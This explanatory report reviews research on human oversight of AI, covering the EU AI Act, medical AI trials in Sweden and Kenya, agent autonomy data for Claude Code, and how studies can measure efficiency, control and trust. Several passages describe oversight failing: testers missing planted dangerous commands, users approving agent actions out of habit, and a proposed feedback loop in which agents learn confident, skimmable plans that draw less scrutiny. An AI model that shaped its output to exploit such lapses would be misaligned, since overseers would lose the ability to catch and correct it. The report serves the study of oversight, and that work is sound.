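Organisations also use several people as independent checks on one another, and a shared agent can undermine this. Two analysts who each chose at random would agree on all four decisions about 6% of the time. If they worked separately with agents that favoured the same options, and each followed the agent 86% of the time, they would agree on all four about 33% of the time. A board that received two matching reports might take the match as confirmation, even though the analysts had heard the same arguments. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including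 in AI safety reviews.

Disagreement between competent people can be useful even when neither side is wrong. If analysts who value small farms and analysts who value total output reach different estimates, the board learns that the answer depends on its priorities. An accuracy score doesn't reflect the value of that information, and an agent that moved everyone to the same estimate would remove it.

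### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risks and the setting, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
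- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

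Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products that other EU safety rules cover, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act deals with accuracy separately, in Article 15, so a developer cannot meet the oversight requirement by showing that a system is usually right. Anthropic's trial suggests that it will be hard to tell whether the oversight is effective. The farming analysis would probably not count as high-risk, but the analysts had most of the powers on the list. They could question the agent, reject its suggestions or stop it at any time, but they were mostly unaware of how much they were relying on it. An inspector who checked only the software's buttons and permissions would not have found this problem.

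### When human control adds little

Ben Green makes a serious case against keeping people in control for its own sake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. The policies can then do harm, because a person's signature makes a faulty algorithm look safe to use and lets the agency and the developer shift blame to the employee who signed. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands planted in Claude Code are a good example of people who could not do the oversight expected of them.

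Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review, rather than let algorithms decide everything. This would move some control from the employee using the algorithm to an institution that can reject it altogether. It also partly addresses the worry about authority, since a public body is better placed than an individual employee to decide whose interests should count.

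Deferring to good advice is not necessarily a loss. The analysts were new to farming, the agent's arguments were honest, and both options were reasonable. Someone who accepts a good argument has used her judgement. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

The coin flips give some reason for doubt. The agent won most decisions whichever side it took, so the outcome usually depended on which argument the analyst heard rather than on which option was better. This hardly matters when one analyst is choosing between two equally good statistical methods, and thinking harder about it would waste her time. It matters more when the options favour different people, as with the weighting of farms, or when thousands of analysts use an agent with the same preferences. An organisation could therefore work out which few technical choices to reserve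 for people, then let the agent settle the rest.

The researchers suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first, but they did not test either idea. Asking first may not be enough, because some analysts gave up positions they had already taken.

### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

If better results are not the only reason to involve a person, complementarity is a doubtful goal for human-AI work. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) that researchers should not treat it as a "stand-alone gold standard". They propose treating past cases of complementarity as "historically grounded evidence" that a way of combining a person and an AI may be reliable for a particular task.

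Their argument draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI usually cannot check it, but she can ask whether the process behind it is credible. One reason to think so is a record of the pair outperforming both the doctor alone and the AI alone (complementarity). Other reasons include stable results after the developer updates the AI, staff with the right skills, and procedures that meet the standards of the field. On this view, complementarity helps the people affected by a decision judge how far to accept it, rather than being an achievement for the designers.

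Ferrario and colleagues give several reasons why complementarity cannot do more than this. It is a relative standard, so a person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time achieve it if together they are right 50% of the time. It can be calculated only once the correct answers are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to follow the AI on the patient in front of her.

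An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor working alone is right for 80% of patients and an AI for 85%, and that both rates are the same for every group.

| Patients | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group (900) | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Minority group (100) | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| All (1,000) | 80% | 85% | 88% |

The doctor and the AI together do better overall than either does alone, but for patients in the minority group they do worse than either alone. A hospital that reported only the last row would have no reason to look for this problem.

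Complementarity also leaves out the effort involved. Ferrario and colleagues recommend aiming for "efficient complementarity", which considers both the size of the gain and the effort needed to achieve it. If the pair is slightly more accurate only because the doctor monitors the AI constantly, the gain may not be worth her time.

The proposal works best for tasks with ground truth, such as classifying skin lesions, where a hospital can record right and wrong answers. No such record could show that an analyst and an agent had weighted the farms correctly. For that decision, the board would need other evidence, such as a note of which options the analyst considered, which ones the agent recommended, and who made the choice.

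## Do the results hold in real workplaces and over time?

Some of the findings hold. In real workplaces, well-chosen control arrangements have saved a lot of work without making results measurably worse, but better work by staff has not always led to better outcomes for the people they serve. The evidence on change over time is weaker. It suggests that people hand more work to AI as they gain experience, but it doesn't show whether they get better or worse at catching its mistakes.

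### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers can learn a lot from outcomes alone if they fix the control arrangement, assign people to it at random and wait for the final results. The best example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the other, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

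The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These later diagnoses show what screening missed without relying on anyone's opinion of the original image.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
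| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement was not much worse, meaning that it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI arrangement met that limit. ecancer's announcement says that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but that difference could be due to chance.

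The saving in work was much clearer. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29%. If workload means the number of readings, 100 mammograms needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so about 88 had only one reader. In that case, the saving came from changing the control arrangement rather than from faster reading.

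Based on the trial's published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI helps find more cancers than that it prevents later ones.

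The researchers could reach these conclusions without measuring trust, because its effects were part of the outcome. If some radiologists ignored the AI and others followed it too readily, the women's results reflect both. A screening service with similar staff, software and rules can reasonably expect similar results. The trial does not show what would happen if the AI cleared some mammograms alone, or if two radiologists read every mammogram with the AI's help. It also cannot show whether radiologists would have found even more cancers if they had better judged when to trust the AI.

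### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, the benefit depended on clinicians taking the AI's advice, unlike the saving in readings in Sweden. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

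*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics after Penda gave an AI decision support tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

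Access to the tool did not ensure that clinicians acted on its advice. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The new version ran automatically, but in the first month clinicians had received only some initial training. During that month, they left red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues whose alerts the system recorded but did not show.

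Penda then had colleagues coach one another, tracked how each clinician responded to alerts and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially, and the tool's effect grew.

Poor timing and slow software were obstacles, as well as distrust. In early tests, advice often came after a clinician had explained the next steps to the patient, when it was awkward to change the plan. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine. The software was also slow when many people used it at once. Penda moved the checks earlier, cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. Changes like these can increase clinicians' reliance on the AI even if their trust in it stays the same.

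The coaching came after some of these fixes and as clinicians gained experience, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement the coaching caused. The rankings also rewarded clinicians for resolving red alerts whether or not the alerts were right, which encourages more reliance but not necessarily better-calibrated trust. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it.

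### Better notes but no clear benefit to patients

A later trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

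| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 14 | 17 |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

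When experts rated 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI had 68% to 74% higher odds of a better rating for their notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. One reason this did not clearly help patients may be that about 98% of them avoided treatment failure even without AI. Another is that the tool reads clinicians' notes and prompts them to fill gaps, so part of the improvement may be in the record rather than the care. The same caution applies to the first study, in which doctors also judged errors from notes. That study also found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards.

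Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20% of them fully and 57% partly. The experts judged the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. This points to under-reliance, although the experts had time to consider each case, while the clinicians had patients waiting.

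The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it shows the effect of having the advice available rather than of following it. The lack of coaching may have reduced the benefit, but the two studies measured different outcomes, so comparing them cannot prove this.

Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. The first study ended on 18 April 2025 and the trial began four days later in the same network, so some clinicians in the group without AI had probably used it before. During the first study, the share of visits in which users received an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes. If they kept that knowledge, the group without AI included some clinicians who had already learned from the tool.

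The cost comparison favours the tool, which cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower. But the researchers decided on this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of installing and supporting the system.

### Advertisements on a real platform

In advertising too, a difference in quality that experts or raters notice may matter little in practice. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 online workers to a human partner or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The pairs had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write, edit, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an advertisement.

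People working with an AI agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people working in pairs. Each pair still produced about a third more in total than one person with an agent, because it had two workers. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text made with agents 0.33 points higher than the pairs' text, and the images 0.13 points lower.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. After allowing for the ratings and the amount spent, they found no difference between the two kinds of team in click rate or cost per click. Each extra rating point for text raised the click rate by only 0.007 percentage points. The agent teams' advantage in text therefore amounted to about two extra clicks per 100,000 appearances, compared with an average of about 150 clicks.

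Efficiency has risen if each worker makes more advertisements and each one performs about as well, provided that the client can use them all. But the agent teams' advertisements were also more alike, especially when people delegated more, and testing them one at a time does not show what a client loses from that similarity. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it cannot show how much the agent helped compared with having no partner.

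People working with an agent made 62% fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs. The agents did 58% of the text work, compared with 50% for each partner in human pairs. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human, but 94.5% of those with an agent thought it was an AI. Those who thought so tended to delegate more than those who did not. Beliefs about a partner may therefore affect who does the work, even when the rules are the same. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so other differences between the participants could explain the result.

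### What short experiments leave out

A short experiment can easily miss rare errors. Participants in a typical study from the 2024 meta-analysis did about 30 tasks. If an AI makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 cases, only about 3% of those participants would see one. Even large trials have this problem. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients.

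One such case can matter a great deal without changing an average. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound from an infant's heart. She credits AI Consult with helping her and says she would have missed the problem "on any other day". A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The story illustrates how the tool can help, but doesn't show how often it helps or how often it distracts clinicians from something else.

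Experiments also tend to make people look at the AI's advice, whereas at work they may never open the tool. Suppose the tool prevents 20% of errors when people use it, but they use it in only 60% of cases. If errors would otherwise be equally common in all cases, it prevents 12% overall. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs the 12% figure, but an experiment that required everyone to use it would measure 20%.

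Ju and Aral's participants also had less at stake than people in real workplaces. They earned $9, had a small chance of a $100 prize, and could not lose a client. People with more at stake might check more carefully, but a busy clinic can leave them less time for checking than an experiment does.

### When the AI's errors become rare

As AI improves, people encounter fewer mistakes, which gives them less reason to check and less practice at it. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, testers became less likely to catch them as sessions went on. This is some of the closest evidence on AI agents, but the test did not vary how often errors occurred. Testers who saw the planted command late had also spent longer approving safe ones, so tiredness, habit and the rarity of danger could each explain the decline. Separating these explanations would require varying the error rate across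 sessions of the same length.

Worse detection does not necessarily mean that more errors get through. The share that gets through is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the person misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a better AI cuts errors from 5% to 1%:

| AI's error rate | Share of errors the person catches | Errors that get through per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20 |
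| 5% | 90% | 5 |
| 1% | 60% | 4 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | None | 10 |

Even if the person stops catching mistakes, the better AI leaves at most 10 errors per 1,000 cases. That is worse than before only if the person used to catch more than 80% of the old AI's mistakes. Less careful checking therefore does the most harm where people used to check very well. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but if the better AI mainly avoids trivial mistakes, the remaining ones may do more harm on average.

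False alarms are a related problem, because people may start to ignore a system that warns them too often. When Penda first tested AI Consult, it gave too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. The details were often worth having, but collecting them all would have required too large a change in how clinicians worked. Penda relaxed the threshold so clinicians would keep paying attention to the most serious alerts.

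### How supervision changes with experience

People who use an AI agent for longer approve fewer of its actions one by one but interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives these figures for Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026:

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the agent run without any manual approval | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
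| Interrupting the agent while it works | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The approval figures compare people who had used the product for fewer than 50 sessions with those who had reached 750. Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but they do it by letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting, instead of approving each step.

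Interruptions should rise somewhat as more sessions use automatic approval, because a user who approves every step can refuse one instead of interrupting. But this shift probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If both kinds of session had the same number of turns, it could do so only if users interrupted about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. Unless the gap is that large, experienced users also interrupt more often within the same kind of session, which gives some support to Anthropic's interpretation.

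Users who interrupt more often don't necessarily catch more mistakes, though. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users had received enough help to continue on their own. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions users failed to stop, so the figures cannot show whether users' trust in the agent was well calibrated.

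The comparison also may not show how individuals change. The approval figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others from the start. People who had bad experiences with the agent may also have stopped using it before they counted as experienced.

Other figures from the same research are less reassuring. Among customers who built their own systems on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Ideally, people would supervise most closely where mistakes are most likely or most harmful. Complexity is only a rough guide to either, and approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But the pattern means experience and selectivity do not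 guarantee close supervision of difficult work.

The agent can partly make up for this by asking for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions save people from watching every step, but they also let the agent decide when a person gets involved. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

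Fewer interventions can also reflect a better agent. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A researcher who saw only the number of interventions could not tell whether people had become less attentive or had less to correct.

Approval settings are also becoming a less reliable sign of trust. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also found that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. In August, the company began making automated checks the default for many customers. Someone who now lets the agent run without manual approval may trust it, or may have left the default settings unchanged.

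### What people can do without the tool

AI can improve people's work without teaching them to do it themselves. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a randomised trial with consultants at BCG, most of whom could not code. One group received ChatGPT and training in how to use it, while the other learned to use public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer questions. The researchers asked each participant to do two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each.

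The researchers scored the work against that of professional data scientists who worked without AI. The ChatGPT group outscored the other group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. ChatGPT users who already had some coding skills matched the data scientists on coding and statistics. But when participants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that the ChatGPT group knew more than the other group.

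The researchers tested participants soon after a few hours of work and found no sign that the ChatGPT group had gained more knowledge. This is not evidence that the consultants lost skills, because most had never had them. The researchers also did not track whether new knowledge faded over several months. Only 487 of the 986 consultants involved submitted work, so the results may not apply to those who dropped out.

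The ChatGPT group was also worse at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, and overestimated its abilities. Using the AI therefore improved their results but made their trust less well calibrated. A study that measured only the quality of their work would have missed this reason to expect trouble on problems the AI cannot solve.

Agweyu and colleagues warn of a different risk, that long reliance on AI could erode skills clinicians already have. They cite a 2025 study of endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel by colonoscopy, at several centres. It pointed to a risk that doctors become less skilled after exposure to AI. The important comparison is how well they detect abnormalities unaided before and after getting used to AI.

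The study was observational, so it cannot show that AI caused any decline. Patients may have differed between the two periods, or doctors may have been busier in the second. Doctors might also have chosen to use AI for certain patients, which would change the mix of patients they examined without it. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months, then have all the doctors examine similar patients without it.

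People can also learn from working with AI. Penda's clinicians received fewer initial red alerts as the first study went on, whereas the consultants showed no sign of learning data science. The clinicians already knew their work, did it themselves and received comments on particular decisions, while the consultants were attempting unfamiliar tasks under time pressure. These differences may explain why only the clinicians seemed to learn, but no one has tested this directly. Some clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert rather than how to treat patients better.

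### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. They extend Bainbridge's warning about fading skills and attention to AI agents, which produce more information than anyone can follow. They expect users to start approving actions out of habit.

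The paper also describes how this could make future agents harder to supervise. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training on their responses will produce more such plans, which encourage even less careful approval. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper does not measure it in a working system.

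Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This distinction is convincing, but it does not show that people cannot learn the harder task. Mitchell and colleagues also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Much of their evidence for lasting damage comes from other kinds of automation, people's own accounts or short studies of other tasks, such as one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with AI.

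Anthropic's usage data provide some evidence that people adapt, since experienced users interrupt more. But people can get better at deciding when to check an agent's work even as they come to understand that work less well. A developer might stop an agent more often because she recognises familiar problems, yet miss a serious fault in code she no longer writes herself. Neither the usage data nor the position paper follows the same people long enough to show whether they get better or worse at catching errors.

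The two sides disagree less about what to do. Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent may do without permission, reserving human attention for decisions that need it and letting people review related changes together, rather than having them approve every command. This is close to the selective supervision that Anthropic describes, but Mitchell and colleagues do not expect experience alone to produce it. They also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and stop rewarding people for the volume of work they approve.

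Two of their other suggestions could help settle the disagreement. An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's work and record how many each person catches over several months. It could also have staff regularly do the same kind of work without AI, which would help them keep their skills and show whether those skills were declining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff rather than support them. Work without AI may be harder to arrange than planting errors, since many of the developers METR tried to study were already unwilling to do it.

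## How can one study measure efficiency, control and trust together?

One study can measure all three if researchers randomly assign control arrangements, record what people think before they see the AI's answer, and keep timing the task until the work is usable. Trust is the hardest to include because researchers can measure it but cannot assign it.

A hospital, for example, might want to know how its radiologists should use AI-drafted X-ray reports. Its researchers could use past X-rays with known outcomes, which would let them test an unreliable AI without putting patients at risk.

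### The control arrangement and the first answer

The researchers should first write down the control arrangement, including who sees the draft and when. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a result comes from the AI or from the rules for using it, yet Shi and colleagues found in their audit that many papers omit them. Writing the rules down is easy, but staff may not follow them, so the software also has to log what people do.

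Each radiologist should then record her own finding, and her confidence in it, before she sees the draft, so that researchers can tell whether she followed the AI or already agreed with it. Participants in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) recorded their answer and confidence first, then saw either advice or a message that none was available, and confirmed or changed their answer.

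But asking people for a first answer changes how they work. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. Those who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, and they rated the AI as less useful. They took no longer, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

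The hospital can measure this side effect by showing a random group of radiologists the AI's answer without first asking for their own. It could then estimate the group's reliance, though not any individual's, by comparing the group with radiologists who work without AI, a method used in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). If 60% of unaided radiologists disagree with the AI about an X-ray, but only 36% of those who see its answer do, the estimated rate of following it is (60 - 36)/60, or 40%.

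### Varying control and reliability separately

The researchers should randomly assign each radiologist either to approve every finding or to review the finished report. Separately, they should randomly assign her an AI that makes serious errors in either 2% or 10% of drafts. The four groups let the hospital separate the effect of the review method from the effect of the AI's error rate, and test whether lighter review is safe only with the better AI. This design requires a larger study and two sets of drafts.

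A study should report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, because an overall average can't show whether a gain came from only one group. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions, of which the AI had answered only 46 correctly. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate on those 46 but brought no meaningful gain on the rest. When people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, their accuracy stayed close to the baseline on both sets.

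A study's description of the AI also has to match what participants experience. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, found studies that told people how accurate an AI was on other data, then showed them cases where its accuracy was different. If a participant in such a study trusts the AI less than its stated accuracy suggests, she may simply have noticed its mistakes.

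### Checking time, rare errors and feedback

To time the work until the report is usable, including checking and corrections, researchers have to decide what counts as work. Fogliato's team assumed that anyone who spent more than 15 minutes on an X-ray had taken a break, so they left out about 3% of cases. People also work at very different speeds. The fastest participant averaged just over a minute per X-ray and the slowest more than six, so comparisons based on small groups are unreliable.

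The AI's errors should be about as common in the study as they are at work. If every fifth draft contained a planted mistake, radiologists would learn to check more carefully than they normally do. But a realistic error rate requires many drafts. The hospital needs roughly 96 errors to estimate the share that radiologists catch, give or take about 10 percentage points. At a 2% error rate, that means 4,800 drafts, or 160 hours of work at two minutes each. The hospital needs even more drafts if some radiologists catch far more errors than others.

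Feedback on whether each answer was right helps distinguish people who cannot judge the AI from people who never had the chance to learn, but it also changes participants during the study. Hullman and colleagues point out that one case teaches a person very little, so studying settled behaviour takes many cases. And if radiologists will not get feedback in their normal work, a study that gives them feedback measures what they could achieve rather than what they will. The hospital could give feedback to a random half of them, though none of the 74 studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined varied feedback this way.

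### Testing again without AI

To find out whether radiologists are learning, becoming careless or losing skills, the hospital has to test them again months later, both with and without AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for how behaviour changes with repeated use.

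They propose assigning some people to use the AI throughout and some never to use it, while others start or stop at different times. Suppose the hospital finds these results in the sixth month:

| Radiologist's experience | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Has never used the AI | 80% |
| Uses the AI for the first time | 88% |
| Has used the AI from the start | 84% |
| Used the AI until now but works without it today | 77% |

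From these invented figures, the researchers can calculate four effects:

- global effect (using the AI throughout or never) = 84 - 80 = +4 points
- immediate effect (using it for the first time) = 88 - 80 = +8 points
- habituation effect (getting used to it) = 84 - 88 = -4 points
- skilling effect (working without it after using it) = 77 - 80 = -3 points

A trial that compared only constant users with people who never used the AI would show a 4-point gain. It would not show that the initial gain had halved or that users had become worse at working alone. However, the extra groups make the estimate of the global effect less precise. Wang and Baiocchi tested their design only in simulations, and they assume that the AI stays the same throughout.

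### Why researchers cannot assign trust

Experimenters can only try to shift trust through information or experience. For example, they could randomly assign half the participants to practise with an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases and half with one that is wrong in 25%, then have everyone review the same drafts. Because of the random assignment, any systematic difference in later results would be due to the practice. But trust might not be the reason, since participants could also learn from the practice what the AI's mistakes look like.

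Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case trust. The standard method assumes that the researchers have measured everything that affects both trust and the results. Randomly assigning the treatment does not guarantee this, as *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) explains. Suppose experts rate their trust at 40 out of 100 and get 90% of cases right, while novices rate theirs at 70 and get 70% right. People with more trust would then do worse even if trust had no effect on anyone. The researchers could adjust for expertise, but they could not check whether they had measured every other shared cause. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) raises the same problem for job seekers' confidence in their ability to search for work.

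Measuring people's trust before each case shows that it came before their decision, but not whether it caused that decision. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people's most recent trust rating correlated with both over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78) and under-reliance (-0.74 to -0.90). These correlations are based on averages for each trust level, which hide much of the variation between individual decisions. Skill or earlier experience with the AI could also have affected both trust and reliance. *Personalized to Persuade* linked reliance to trust in the AI's competence, but found no evidence that trust explained how the AI's warmth or personalisation affected reliance.

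Other methods replace one assumption with another:

- *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes encouragement designs, in which researchers randomly assign a message or incentive meant to change the intermediate step. To isolate trust, the message must affect results only through trust. Information about the AI's accuracy fails this test if it also tells people which cases to check.
- Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, examines methods that use differences in how strongly a treatment affects different kinds of people. They allow for unmeasured shared causes, but assume that the effect of trust, and any other effect of the treatment, is the same for all those kinds of people. That is doubtful if experts and novices use AI differently.
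- *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) uses survey experiments in which researchers set the intermediate step directly by showing it to some participants. This has no equivalent for trust, because telling a radiologist that she trusts the AI does not make it true.

The hospital can safely report how the practice changed trust, reliance and results, because it assigned the practice at random. If it also estimates how much of the change in results came through trust, it needs to state clearly the extra assumptions behind that estimate.

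The trust question should also be about the specific AI in the study. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with AI agents on long tasks, asks participants whether they prefer to let AI complete large parts of their work before reviewing it. Their answers describe a working style, which could reflect convenience as much as trust. In a study of X-ray diagnosis, researchers could instead ask participants how likely the AI is to be right about a particular X-ray, then compare the answers with the AI's actual accuracy.

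### How many participants the study needs

Testing whether two factors interact usually takes many more people than testing either one alone. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. Suppose N people are divided equally among the hospital's four groups, and their scores have the same standard deviation, σ, in each group. The main effect of control is the difference between the two halves of the sample. The interaction compares that effect between the two AIs, so it depends on four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample. Their standard errors, which measure uncertainty due to chance, are:

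- main effect: √[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N
- interaction: √[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people. If it is also half as large, detecting it as reliably takes 4 × 4, or 16, times as many.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, it must be about 2.8 times its standard error. If σ is 10 percentage points, the hospital needs:

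| Effect to detect | Calculation | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 2.8 points | (2.8 × 20 / 2.8)² | 400 |
| Interaction of 5.6 points | (2.8 × 40 / 5.6)² | 400 |
| Interaction of 2.8 points | (2.8 × 40 / 2.8)² | 1,600 |
| Interaction of 1.4 points | (2.8 × 40 / 1.4)² | 6,400 |

With 400 participants, the hospital would have about a 10% chance of detecting the 1.4-point interaction. If it found a significant result, the estimate would average nearly 5 points, more than three times the true size.

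The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the main effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable default rather than a rule. In the earlier invented example of lighter review, the average effect is three extra errors per 100 reports and the interaction is six, so detecting the interaction would take no more people than detecting the average effect. But the example groups people by how much trust they already had, so it cannot show that trust caused the difference.

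A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that two factors work independently. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested AI advice with and without money at stake. The interaction between advice and money was not significant for how often people declined to answer, but it was for accuracy. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which outcomes matter most and report a confidence interval for each interaction.

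### What current proposals offer

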